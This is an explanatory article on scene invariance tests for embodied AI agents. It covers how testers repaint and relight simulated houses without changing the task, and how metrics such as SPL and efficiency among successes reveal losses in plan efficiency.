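# Scene invariance tests for vision-language embodied agents: whether materials, lighting and decor alter plan efficiency

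## What is a scene invariance test?

A scene invariance test checks whether an embodied agent behaves the same way when only the appearance of its surroundings changes. An embodied agent is a system that perceives a real or simulated place and acts in it by moving around or handling objects. The tester gives the agent the same task in an original scene and a changed one, which differ in features such as wall paint, floor material, lamps and ornaments. Everything the task depends on stays the same. If the agent succeeds in only one scene, or succeeds in both but takes needless detours in one, it is reacting to something irrelevant to the task, unless the difference is due to chance.

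Suppose somebody tells a household robot to put an apple in the fridge. The apple is on the counter, the fridge is beside the door, and the robot starts at the sink. Decorators then paint the cream walls dark green, replace the oak cabinet fronts with steel ones and fit a dimmer, yellower bulb, without moving the apple, the fridge or the robot. The shortest way to do the job hasn't changed, so the robot should need about as many movements as before. Such changes are cosmetic, meaning that they alter how a scene looks but not the goal, the possible actions or the best plan.

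Most tests of this kind run in a simulator, a program that renders a place in 3D and works out what each action does. Redecorating a room there usually takes a few lines of code. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator that many later studies build on. Its first version offered 120 near photo-realistic kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. After every action, it returns a picture from the agent's camera and a record of the objects' states. An action fails if its conditions do not hold. For example, an agent on the far side of the room cannot open the microwave.

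An episode is one attempt at a task. It begins from a set position and ends when the agent stops, completes the task or runs out of steps. The apple errand is close to a standard task. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) includes putting a washed apple in a refrigerator among its household tasks, which are built in AI2-THOR. The agent chooses among 13 actions: five for moving and looking around, seven for handling objects, and one for ending the episode. The example solutions average 50 actions.

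### What the agent puts out

The possible meanings of "plan" and "efficiency" depend on the agent's output, which differs a lot between navigation agents, robot-arm controllers and high-level planners.

Navigation agents only move. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for them, divides the field into two tasks: object-goal navigation, where the agent must find and reach an object of a named kind, and vision-and-language navigation, where it follows a written route instruction through a building. The output is a string of small movements. In the set-up of Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, the agent can go forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or tilt its camera up or down, and it succeeds once the goal object is visible and within 1.5 metres. Such an agent could do the walking part of the apple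 errand and no more. It never writes a plan down, so its plan is simply the route it takes, and its efficiency is how close that route comes to the shortest one. (Some navigation agents read instructions. Those of Srivastava and colleagues take no language at all.)

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. A command to a robot arm is often seven numbers: three for how far the hand shifts, three for how it rotates, and one that opens or closes the gripper (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *EmbodiedBench*). VLA models issue commands in short batches, for instance 4 or 50 at a time. For these models, the plan is the path of the hand through the air, and efficiency depends on the length of that path, or on the time or number of commands it takes.

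A vision-language planner works at a higher level. It uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, to write a list of steps that other software carries out. With the eight skills that Yang and colleagues provide for household tasks, the plan for the apple errand might be: find an apple, pick up the apple, find the fridge, open the fridge, put down the apple, close the fridge. These steps are easy to count, but the count can be misleading. "Find an apple" may require only a glance at the counter or a search of the whole kitchen, so the robot can walk twice as far while the plan stays at six steps.

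### The test stated formally

Write E for the original kitchen, g for the redecoration and g(E) for the changed kitchen. Let τ(E) be the agent's behaviour in E when it receives the instruction, and let d measure how far apart two behaviours are. The agent passes if

d(τ(E), τ(g(E))) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance. The tolerance has to be there because many agents do not repeat themselves exactly even in an unchanged room. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, use a condition of this form for changes in brightness, with d as a distance between two paths of the robot's hand.

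The choice of d can change the result of the test. Suppose the robot passes a table in the middle of the kitchen on the left when the walls are cream and on the right when they are green. The difference is large if d compares whole paths, but zero if d compares only their length (in distance, steps or actions) and both routes are equally long. Comparing lengths is right for a question about efficiency, and the condition becomes |C(E) − C(g(E))| ≤ δ, where C is the length of the agent's run. A tester who cares about predictability, perhaps because people share the kitchen with the robot, may well prefer the stricter comparison of paths.

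### Why compare the agent with itself?

A tester often has no correct answer to compare the agent's output with. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any procedure that decides whether an output is correct. A simulator can judge success by checking whether the apple is inside the fridge, but efficiency is harder to judge. The example solutions of Shridhar and colleagues come from a planning program that has the full state of the room, while the agent has only its camera. An agent that must first look for the apple will therefore take longer than the example, even if it searches efficiently. In a real kitchen, no such planning program is available.

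Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round the problem, and one of their examples fits the kitchen well. A program returns what is supposedly the shortest path between two points in a large network, and nobody can feasibly check it. If every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester swaps the end points and runs the program again. If the two lengths differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester still does not know the true distance. Chen and colleagues note that the two paths may differ as long as their lengths are equal.

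A metamorphic relation is a stated relation that should hold between a system's outputs on two related inputs. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing trained agents. Whenever inputs x and y stand in a relation r_i, the outputs P(x) and P(y) must stand in a relation r_o. For the apple errand, r_i is "the same kitchen apart from its looks" and r_o is "the same cost, within the tolerance".

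Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, applied this idea to language-guided navigation agents. Under their Scene Invariance Property, changing materials, lighting or decorative items should not lead the agent to a more efficient plan than it found in the original scene. Suppose the robot takes 40 steps to the fridge in the cream kitchen and 30 in the green one. The furniture has not moved, so the 30-step route was also available in the cream kitchen. A tester can therefore tell that the 40-step route was not optimal without working out the best route.

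This relation only detects plans that get shorter after the redecoration. A robot that goes from 30 steps to 40 satisfies it, even though a householder would complain about that loss of efficiency. The relation suits its purpose, which is to expose poor plans in the original scene, but testing whether redecoration reduces efficiency requires checking for longer plans as well. A violation proves that a shorter route existed, but not that the redecoration led the agent to find it. An agent whose behaviour varies from run to run would sometimes find a shorter route in the unchanged cream kitchen too.

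Passing a scene invariance test is weaker evidence than failing one. Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A robot that performs equally badly in both kitchens passes, and so does one with its camera covered. Yang and colleagues found that removing the images cut performance by 40 to 70% on tasks that demand low-level movements, but made little difference on tasks where the model only chooses high-level steps. A planner may therefore seem unaffected by decor because it makes little use of its images.

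### Failing the task and taking the long way round

In the green kitchen, the robot may put the apple in the fridge in the same six steps as before. It may also fail, perhaps because it never recognises the fridge against the new steel cabinets. A third outcome, which is easy to overlook, is that it succeeds with a longer plan. For example, it might find a cabinet, open it and close it again before going to the fridge, taking nine steps instead of six.

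A success check counts the nine-step run as a full success. If the robot completes 90 errands out of 100 in each kitchen, its success rate is 90% in both and it looks perfectly invariant, even if every errand took 50% longer in the green kitchen. Wu and colleagues call a plan a non-optimal decision if it reaches the goal but a more efficient successful plan exists. In the most striking lighting case they show, the agent took 149 steps to reach a bed in a brightly lit scene and 44 in a dimmer version of the same scene. They attribute the difference to contrast, because the bed blended into its background in the strong light and the agent missed it on first entering the room. Both runs count as successes, so the success rate doesn't reflect the 105-step difference. This is one hand-picked pair, and dimming the light happened to help.

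Valle and colleagues make a similar criticism of how robot arms are tested. The usual test for "pick the apple" checks only whether the gripper holds the apple at the end, so an arm can pass even if it takes a roundabout path, collides with something or drops an object along the way.

A step limit can turn a long plan into a failed one. Srivastava and colleagues end an episode after 200 steps; Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *RobustNav*, allow 300. A detour does not change the success rate unless it pushes the agent past the limit, in which case the episode counts as a failure even if the agent would have arrived eventually. Wu and colleagues record one agent that reached a toilet after 367 steps, which would have been a failure under either of those limits. A combined score such as SPL (success weighted by path length) cannot separate longer paths from additional failures,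 because it is lower for successes with extra distance and zero for failures. Separating them requires both the success rate and the efficiency among successes, meaning the mean ratio of shortest path to path taken over successful attempts only.

### Where the test comes from

Roboticists varied the look of simulated rooms to train models before anyone did so to test invariance. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone's collision avoidance entirely in simulated hallways with randomised textures, lighting and furniture, then used it to fly a real drone indoors. The variety was meant to force the network to rely on the shape of the space rather than surface appearance. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, went further and abandoned realism. They covered simulated tables, floors and objects in random colours, gradients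 and checker patterns, and varied the lights and camera position. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world might look to the model like "just another variation". Their detector, trained only on simulated images, located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average.

Invariance testing developed around image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to images, such as blur, noise, fog and altered brightness, each at five strengths, and measured how often classifiers still gave the right label. It also measured how often a classifier gave the same label before and after a slight disturbance, whether or not that label was right. This second measurement is an invariance test, and it can be run without knowing the correct labels.

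Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues named the invariance test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a paper on testing language models, and credited metamorphic testing as the inspiration. The tester edits the input in a way that should not affect the model's prediction, then checks that the prediction stays the same. For example, changing the place name in an airline customer's tweet should not change whether the model classifies the tweet as positive or negative. This edit changed the prediction in 20.8% of cases for Google's commercial sentiment model and 7.0% for Microsoft's.

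Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested embodied agents with four of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, plus low light, a narrower field of view and a cracked lens. They reported success and SPL for agents given a coordinate or an object category as their goal. Most of these changes affect the camera rather than the room, so they test something different. A cracked lens removes information, so some loss of efficiency is reasonable even for a very good agent, but the same loss is harder to justify after a change such as green paint, which generally removes none.

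*Mind2Act World* (2026) runs the same instances of each robot manipulation task in a "Clean" setting with a fixed appearance and a "Random" setting that varies clutter, table and floor materials, and lighting. A drop in performance between the two settings shows that the scene matters, but not which of these changes caused the drop. Identifying the cause requires single-factor tests, which change one visual property and hold the others fixed. Srivastava and colleagues ran such tests on surface materials, lighting, sky, clutter and the appearance of objects. They checked in the simulator that each altered house kept the same reachable floor positions, start positions and number of goal objects.

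## How do testers change a scene's look without changing the task?

What a camera records in a room depends on the materials of the surfaces, the position of the camera, the lighting, and the shapes and positions of the things in the room. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, a test of how well VLMs read difficult images of places where robots work, write this as

I = F(M, V, L, G)

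where I is the image and M, V, L and G stand for material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry. A cosmetic change alters M or L and leaves V and G alone. New paint changes M and a new bulb changes L, whereas moving the fridge changes G and lowering the robot's camera changes V.

### What paint and bulbs do to an image

The rendering equation, which realistic graphics programs solve approximately for each visible point, shows where each factor comes in. In the form that Wu, Zhao and colleagues give, it is

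L_o(x, ω_o) = ∫_Ω f_r(x, ω_i, ω_o) · L_i(x, ω_i) · max(0, ω_i · n) dω_i

Take x to be a spot on the kitchen wall. L_o is the light that leaves this spot in the direction ω_o, towards the camera. Light can reach the spot from many directions, and for each direction ω_i the equation multiplies three quantities. L_i is how much light arrives from there. The term f_r, the bidirectional reflectance distribution function, is how strongly the material sends that light on towards the camera, and it differs between matt paint, oak and steel. The last term allows for slant: n points straight out of the wall, so light that grazes the wall counts for less than light that hits it head-on, and light from behind counts for nothing. The integral adds up the products over all directions. (A surface that glows, such as a bulb, needs an extra term.)

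Green paint changes f_r, and a dimmer bulb changes L_i. The equation multiplies these terms, so their effects on the image don't simply add up. A wall that reflects half as much light, under a lamp half as strong, looks a quarter as bright; adding the two losses would make it black. Each spot also receives light reflected from other surfaces, so a green wall tints a white ceiling green. Changing a single setting will therefore affect parts of the image that the tester didn't directly change.

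Changes to material and lighting are not always cosmetic. *RoboStressBench* lists transparent objects and mirror reflections under material, and images too dark to show detail under lighting, because its purpose is to make the evidence hard to see. An invariance test needs changes that leave the evidence about as easy to get as before, and the tester has to check that they do.

### Building and checking a redecorated house

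Srivastava and colleagues give the most careful example of changing a scene's look while keeping the task fixed. Their navigation agents take no language, and the researchers report success rates rather than path efficiency, but their method would suit other agents too. They began with five houses from ProcTHOR-10k, a collection of computer-generated houses for AI2-THOR. The houses range from 128 to 681 reachable floor positions on a 25-centimetre grid. Each house has one fixed goal, which is a bed in three houses, a fridge in one and a television in one. The researchers kept a fifth of the floor positions out of training, drew 25 start poses (positions and headings) from these, and used the same 25 in every version of the house.

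They then made variants of each house by changing one of six things:

- the materials of the walls, floors and ceilings
- the lighting
- the sky outside
- the look of objects other than the goal
- the look of the goal object
- clutter, meaning two to eight small objects on existing surfaces

The testers changed an object's look by replacing its 3D model with another of the same type, for example one fridge with another. This changes the object's shape as well as its surface. They swapped the goal object in only four of the five houses, because they had no replacement with the same footprint for the fifth.

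Every changed house then had to pass three checks in the simulator: the reachable positions had to match the original's, each start pose had to remain reachable, and the number of goal objects had to stay the same. The position check would catch a bulkier armchair that narrows a passage, and the count would catch a second television. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the checks on three separate loads of each house, because a simulator may not set up a scene identically every time. They loaded one extra set of houses, built to study the goal object, only once. They also fixed all objects in place so that the agent could not block its own path by pushing a chair.

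Routes can still differ in length after a scene passes these checks, so the testers also measured the routes. The table gives the largest change in walking distance from any start pose to the goal's surface. It also gives the colour shift, which is roughly how far the pixel values in the 25 starting views would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 255, to turn the original mix of colours into the new one.

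| What changed | Largest change in distance to the goal | Shift in colour, lowest and highest house |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 0.00 m | 8.3 to 70.7 |
| Lighting | 0.00 m | 3.0 to 8.1 |
| Sky | 0.00 m | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Clutter | 0.00 m | 0.0 to 4.2 |
| Other objects | 0.07 m | 0.6 to 6.4 |
| Goal object | 0.49 m | 0.1 to 1.2 |

Replacing the goal object can move the goal, even when the change hardly shows in the picture. Half a metre is about two forward steps for these agents, which is enough to spoil a measurement of efficiency. Suppose the shortest route is 5 metres in the original house and the new fridge is 0.49 metres further away. An agent that takes the new shortest route scores 5/5.49, or 0.91, rather than 1 if the tester still uses the old distance. Srivastava and colleagues measured the distances used for SPL once, in the original house, so an SPL score based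 on them would carry this error wherever a new goal object changed the distance. Repainting and relighting don't change the distance, so a test of efficiency could use those variants as they are.

An episode counts as a success only if the goal is visible, but none of their checks compares what the agent can see. A taller sofa with the same footprint would leave every floor position reachable and every distance unchanged while hiding the bed from half the room. When testers swap objects or add clutter, they should also compare the positions from which the goal is visible.

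The colour column shows whether the agent had anything to react to. In four of the five houses, the clutter shifted the colours by 0.1 or less, so it was nearly absent from the starting views. An agent might meet it later in the episode, but coping with clutter this slight is not much of an achievement. Repainting changed one house more than eight times as much as another, but Srivastava and colleagues found that the size of the shift was a poor guide to how much harm it did.

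The six settings also overlap. The new sky changed the light indoors, and in the house with the fridge it shifted the red values by 17.5 but the blue values by only 2.9. The lighting variants were closer to a plain change in brightness. Both sky and lighting change L_i, the incoming light in the rendering equation, so the scene file lists them separately even though they are not separate physical factors.

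### The tools and their side effects

Most tools for changing a scene's look come from training, where the aim is variety and the task doesn't need to stay the same. Testers therefore have to choose the functions that leave the task unchanged.

In AI2-THOR, a single command changes the materials in a room. According to the *domain randomization* page from Ai2, which maintains the simulator, each object gets a new material only from a similar type of object, so a chair never gets a plant's material and an apple never gets an orange's. Resetting the scene restores the original materials. The tester can also restrict the choice to materials from the simulator's training, validation or test rooms, which helps when testing how an agent copes with surfaces it has never seen. In a training room, however, excluding the training materials causes an error, so some of the new materials there may be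 ones the agent has already seen in other rooms.

A second command multiplies the brightness of the lamps by a random factor, from 0.5 to 1.5 in Ai2's example, and can also colour their light. The example allows any hue at half saturation or more, chosen once for all lamps or separately for each, so a kitchen may be lit in strong red or blue. A tint that strong removes information that a yellower bulb would preserve. Under deep red light, for example, a green apple and a black worktop look much alike.

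The same page describes a command that gives every object a random colour, which Ai2 calls much less realistic, and one that moves portable objects to new places. Moving objects changes the task and also changes their identifiers, which contain their coordinates. A success check that uses an apple's old identifier could therefore record a failure even when the robot has completed the task.

Isaac Sim, a simulator from the chip-maker NVIDIA, also mixes cosmetic changes with other kinds. NVIDIA's *Randomizer Examples* lists the lighting and a cup's colour, texture, position and size as things to vary. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) used Isaac Sim to relight 90 scanned buildings for robots that follow written routes. They lit the buildings with a disc-shaped lamp, set to 5,000 for day and 300 for night, or with a lamp on the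 robot itself. Shadows from the robot's lamp move whenever the robot does, so the lighting depends on the viewpoint. The scanned surfaces are photographs, so shadows and highlights from the day of the scan stay on the walls under any new lighting. The scans also had holes in the floor that could trap a robot's leg, and volunteers had to mend the holes by hand before testing.

Materials in a simulator can also have physical properties. *VLNVerse* (2025), a set of 263 hand-made environments for Isaac Sim, assigns mass, friction and reflectivity to the objects an agent can handle. If replacing an oak tray with a steel one also changes its mass and friction, the task changes for a robot arm handling the tray but not for a robot that only walks past it.

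*LIBERO-Plus*, which tests robot arms run by VLA models, changes each scene by editing the files that define it. It draws on 950 textures for the surroundings and can alter the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights and whether objects cast shadows. Switching off shadows removes a cue to how high the gripper is above the table. The lighting task in *ESI-Bench* (2026) keeps the layout fixed by placing the objects first and then adjusting only the lights.

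Testers who have only photographs can use a generative model to edit them, for instance to darken a kitchen or make a cup transparent. The model redraws the picture, so it may also shift a handle or lose a spoon. Wu, Zhao and colleagues include edited images in *RoboStressBench*. They kept the original answer to "where is the object?" only if the two pictures still lined up pixel by pixel, and otherwise marked the object again. Edited pictures suit a VLM that answers questions about a still image or plans from one. They are of little use for measuring a route, because an agent cannot move through them, there is no shortest path to compute, and separate edits of successive views might not match.

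### Single changes, ladders, random draws and everything at once

Once several changes are available, the way a tester combines them decides which conclusions the results can support.

Changing one factor at a time shows most clearly what caused a difference in behaviour. If only the lamp differs between the two kitchens, the lamp caused any difference beyond chance. The more finely the tester divides the settings, the more specific the explanation can be. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, changes an object's colour separately from its texture, and treats the object the arm moves separately from the one that receives it. It also changes the table, background, lamp colour, distracting objects and camera, for a total of 11 visual changes. It runs 200 episodes of each of its 28 tasks under each change, so the visual changes alone could take up to 61,600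 runs per model.

Even a clean single-factor result applies only to the particular change tested. Srivastava and colleagues made only one repainted version of each house, and they point out that they therefore can't separate the effect of the repaint from the effect of the house. The effects of separate changes also don't predict their combined effect. For one of the team's agents, the losses from five single changes added up to 94 percentage points of success, but making all five changes together lowered success by 64 points. For another agent, the sum was 34 points and the combined loss was 45.

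A cumulative ladder adds changes one after another and tests the agent at each rung. Srivastava and colleagues built two ladders that end in the same house. The first changes surfaces, lighting and sky, then adds new objects, then clutter. The second starts with clutter, then changes lighting and sky, then adds new objects, and repaints the surfaces last. The drop between two rungs is the effect of the added change in a scene that already has the earlier ones, so it depends on the order. Repainting lowered one agent's success by 35 points by itself but by only 15 as the last rung, when its success was already lower. Srivastava and colleagues ordered the second ladder from the smallest average effect to the largest after seeing how the same agents did on the single changes, so its small early drops are a product of the design. RoboVerse's *Tutorial 12*, a guide to varying scenes for training,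 has levels that go from new materials up to a new scene, new lighting and a new camera position, so the top of its ladder changes more than the scene's look.

Testers can also generate many variants at random instead of making one by hand. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generated 18,604 scenes for robot arms this way. Its program picks the objects for the task at random, rejects pairings that make no sense, such as an apple that has to rest on a ball, and places the objects at least a set distance apart. It can then add distracting objects, multiply the strength of the light by a random factor, and shift or turn the camera slightly. Averaging over many scenes keeps the result from depending on a single variant. But if everything varies from scene to scene, a failure might be due to the lighting, the position of the apple or the can next to it. *VLATest* can switch the lighting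 and camera changes on and off separately, so it also allows comparisons in which the objects stay the same. Similarly, repainting each ProcTHOR house twenty times at random, with everything else fixed, would separate the effect of repainting in general from the effect of any one choice of paint.

Finally, a tester can change everything at once, as in the random setting of *Mind2Act World*, but then can't tell which change was responsible for a result. Like the last step of a test that adds changes one at a time, this measures their combined effect, which is what a robot faces when it moves to a different home, but it takes only one extra scene. If success holds up, the tester may be able to skip the single-factor tests. Skipping them is less safe when measuring efficiency, because a change that lengthens the route can cancel one that shortens it. The combined condition in *Colosseum V2*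 also changes instructions, object sizes and starting positions along with colours, so a failure there might have nothing to do with looks.

### Borderline cases

Darkness is the most common case where it's doubtful that only the scene's look has changed. In the rendering equation, as the incoming light L_i approaches zero, so does the outgoing light L_o, whatever the material, and the picture no longer shows where the fridge is. The change is formally cosmetic, since the fridge hasn't moved and the shortest route is the same. But an agent that can no longer see across the kitchen has to walk around to search it, so a longer route is the right response. How much darkness is acceptable depends on the agent's sensors. Wang, Xia and colleagues found that agents with only a colour camera did much worse in low light, while agents that also measured depth were less affected. The sensible limit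 is the point at which the agent can no longer recognise the goal from places where it could before. Past that limit, the test measures how well an agent copes with missing information. Very bright light can cross the same limit by washing out the picture.

An instruction that names a colour makes the colour part of the task. In one *RoboFollow* (2026) test, a robot arm has to move a yellow slab and "avoid passing over the red slab". When the testers swap the red slab with the green one, the correct path changes, and an arm that repeats its old movement is wrong. Written routes through buildings often contain phrases like "past the wooden table" or "stop at the blue door", so a tester must read every instruction before repainting the building. Descriptions by position need the same care. When *LIBERO-Plus* moves the bowl in a task that asks for "the black bowl next to the cookie box", it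 keeps the bowl next to the box.

A transparent door is harder to classify. Suppose the tester replaces the wooden kitchen door with a glass one of the same size. The floor plan, the possible actions and the shortest route stay the same, and only a material has changed. Yet the robot can now see the fridge from the hall and need not search the living room, so an efficient searcher takes a shorter route than before. The reverse can happen too, if the robot mistakes the closed glass door for an opening. A mirror, meanwhile, can show a second fridge where there is none. Glass and mirrors change what an agent can learn from a given place, and a test of pure looks should leave them alone. (Glass also falls outside the equation above, which covers light that a surface reflects but not light that passes through it.)

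Clutter changes a scene's geometry, and *RoboStressBench* classes it that way, but it can be harmless to an agent that only walks. In the ProcTHOR houses, small objects on a table did not change any distances. For a robot arm, a jar beside the apple may block the best grasp. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also expect the arm to avoid touching the extra objects, which may require a longer movement. *VLATest* may put a Pepsi can beside the Coke can that the arm should pick up, which makes the task harder for any agent because it must now read the label. Decor on a distant shelf would be a fairer test of invariance.

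In the last case, floors and walls help an agent work out where it is. Srivastava and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same house with the goal in the same place. They acknowledge that an agent may partly memorise where the goal is and use the surfaces to tell its own position, so their repaint may have removed useful landmarks along with irrelevant decoration. If the new paint varies from room to room as much as the old, the house is still as easy to learn and only the agent's memory is out of date, but if every room is now the same white, the agent can't recover those landmarks by relearning the house. When an agent has seen neither version before, it has no memory of the old paint, so a difference in its routes is easier to attribute to appearance alone.

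### A checklist for a valid changed scene

1. Read the instruction again in the changed scene. It should still pick out the same object or route, and no colour, material or position that it mentions should have changed.
2. Compare the reachable positions, the start poses and the number of goal objects with those of the original scene, and repeat the comparison on several loads.
3. Recompute the shortest route from every start pose. It is not enough that the goal remains reachable, which is what *EvoNav-Bench* (2026) confirms with AI2-THOR's route planner after it moves objects around a house, because a reachable goal may still be further away.
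4. Check that the goal is visible from the same places, in pictures at the resolution that the agent receives. Srivastava and colleagues used images of 128 by 128 pixels or smaller for most of their agents, and a person at a full-size screen would see more.
5. Keep the camera's position, angle and field of view the same.
6. For robot arms, keep mass, friction and collision shapes the same, then replay a successful recorded movement in the changed scene. It should succeed again. *LIBERO-Plus* uses replay in this way when it adds distracting objects to its training scenes, and keeps only the runs that still work.
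7. Measure how much the pictures changed, including views from along the route, so that a lack of effect doesn't merely reflect a change that the agent never saw.
8. Save the random seed, the materials and the lamp settings, so that every agent gets the same pair of scenes.
9. Choose the variants before looking at how agents perform on them. *LIBERO-Plus* began with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of its baseline models solved, which left 10,030 after balancing. That makes a harder benchmark, but failure rates on what remains overstate the effect of an ordinary change of lamp or wallpaper.

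## How is a loss of plan efficiency measured, and when is it more than chance?

A tester runs the agent in two scenes that differ only in appearance and compares how directly it completes the task in each. For agents that move around, most studies use SPL (success weighted by path length). Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended it as the main measure of navigation in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls it a key metric.

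### SPL and its two parts

For N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

where S_i is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 if it fails, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and p_i is the length of the path the agent took. A robot that walks 8 metres to a fridge 6 metres away scores 0.75. The maximum in the denominator stops any episode from scoring more than 1.

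In examples from Anderson and colleagues, an agent has an SPL of 0.5 if it succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, or if it always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. SPL alone therefore doesn't distinguish extra failures from longer routes.

The two can be separated with a little algebra. Let n be the number of successes. Failures add nothing to the sum, so multiplying and dividing by n gives

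SPL = (n/N) × (1/n) Σ ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i), with the sum over successes only

which is the success rate times the efficiency among successes. Anyone who has a study's SPL and success rate can therefore recover the efficiency among successes by dividing one by the other, provided the agent succeeded at least once.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 errands to the fridge in the cream kitchen and completes 80, each with an efficiency of 0.75, so its SPL is 0.60. In the green kitchen it completes only 40, again with an efficiency of 0.75 each, so its SPL is 0.30. SPL halves because the green paint makes the robot fail more often, although its successful routes are as direct as before.

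Dividing SPL by the success rate deals with this case but can mislead in another. Suppose 60 of the 100 errands are easy because the robot can see the fridge from the start, and 40 are hard because it has to search.

| | Cream kitchen | Green kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errands completed, and their efficiency | 60, at 0.90 | 60, at 0.85 |
| Hard errands completed, and their efficiency | 40, at 0.50 | 10, at 0.50 |
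| Success rate | 100% | 70% |
| SPL | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency among successes | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Efficiency on the 70 errands completed in both | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Average efficiency among successes rises from 0.74 to 0.80, even though no route got shorter and 60 got longer. The average rises because 30 hard errands that had lowered it now fail and are excluded.

The fair comparison uses only the episodes that the agent solved in both scenes. On those 70 errands, efficiency falls from 0.84 to 0.80, which is the actual loss. For these episodes, the tester can also divide the new path length by the old one. A cosmetic change leaves the shortest path length ℓ_i unchanged, so ℓ_i cancels out of the ratio. This helps when the shortest path is uncertain. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of agents in Minecraft, computes its reference routes with a simplified model of how players move. An error in such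 a route would distort an SPL score but not the ratio of two path lengths.

Because of this restriction, the result applies only to episodes the agent still completed after the redecoration, which are usually the easier ones. The result therefore has to be reported alongside the success rate. If the agent varies from run to run, chance also affects which borderline episodes are included. Running every episode several times in each scene reduces this problem.

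### What other measures add, and what they miss

SPL counts only distance, so turning on the spot doesn't lower it, as Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) point out in *ObjectNav Revisited*. The agents of Srivastava and colleagues turn 30 degrees at a time, so a full look around takes 12 actions, while a 5-metre straight route takes 20 forward moves. If such an agent looked all the way round five times on that route in the green kitchen, it would use 80 actions instead of 20, but its SPL wouldn't change. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that pauses don't lower SPL either, and that the shortest route isn't always the fastest, since a robot may have to slow down for tight corners.

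Batra and colleagues describe two further properties of SPL. First, the same detour lowers the score less on a longer route. A detour of 1 metre reduces it to 0.67 on a 2-metre route but only to 0.91 on a 10-metre one. Second, if a house has several chairs, SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest path to the nearest chair. An agent that walks past a repainted chair and stops at a distant one therefore succeeds with a low score, even if it went straight to the chair it chose.

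An action count includes turns. Efficiency is then the number of actions in the best plan divided by the number the agent used, so the planner that took nine steps on the six-step apple errand scores 0.67. But the count depends on the size of each action. A robot that moves 10 centimetres at a time needs more actions than one that moves 25, so counts can't be compared across robots the way distances can. For vision-language planners, a tester can also count planner calls, the number of times the software requests a plan from the VLM, and compare them with the fewest the task needs. Extra calls take time and cost money, but the number of calls doesn't measure the length of each plan or how far the robot travels to carry it out.

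The 2026 survey also defines trajectory length, the average distance over all episodes, including failures. This average can fall because the agent stops early, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean better efficiency. The survey's oracle success rate is a more useful companion to SPL. It is the share of episodes in which the agent came close enough to the goal at any moment, whether or not it stopped there. If success drops in the green kitchen but oracle success doesn't, the robot still reaches the fridge as often but fails to stop there more often.

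**Performance retention** expresses a score in the changed scene as a fraction of the same agent's original score. *NavTrust* averages this fraction over K kinds of change:

PRS = (1/K) Σ m_k / m_0

where m is either the success rate or SPL, m_0 is its value without any change and m_k its value under change k. For a single change, the identity above still applies: retention of SPL equals retention of success times retention of efficiency among successes. Across image corruptions such as blur, lens flare and low light, *NavTrust* reports retention of 0.62 for success and 0.64 for SPL for NaVid, an agent that follows written routes. That suggests that NaVid failed much more often but took routes about as efficient as before when it succeeded. Yet *NavTrust* also says that agents which succeed under corruption typically take longer paths. Both could be true if the hard episodes dropped out,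 as in the invented kitchen above. The published averages can't settle it, because they don't cover the same episodes.

Retention is unreliable for weak agents. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 100 episodes before a scene change and 3 of 100 after it, its retention is 0.75, but the difference is a single episode. A drop in percentage points can make weak agents look robust, because they have little to lose. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robot-arm models with mid-task changes, such as a moved target or a switch in the lighting. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11.0 points from a starting success rate of 26.1%, while MolmoAct2 dropped 13.4 points from 80.3%. SmolVLA therefore retained only 57% of its success rate, and MolmoAct2 retained 83%. A study should report the scores with and without the change, so that readers can calculate either measure.

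**Fréchet distance** compares the shapes of two paths. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Each can slow down or stop, but neither can turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both of them reach the end. In symbols,

F(A, B) = min over α, β of max over t of ‖A(α(t)) − B(β(t))‖

where A and B are the paths, and α and β set how far along them the person and the dog are at time t. Valle and colleagues used this distance to compare the paths of a robot's hand.

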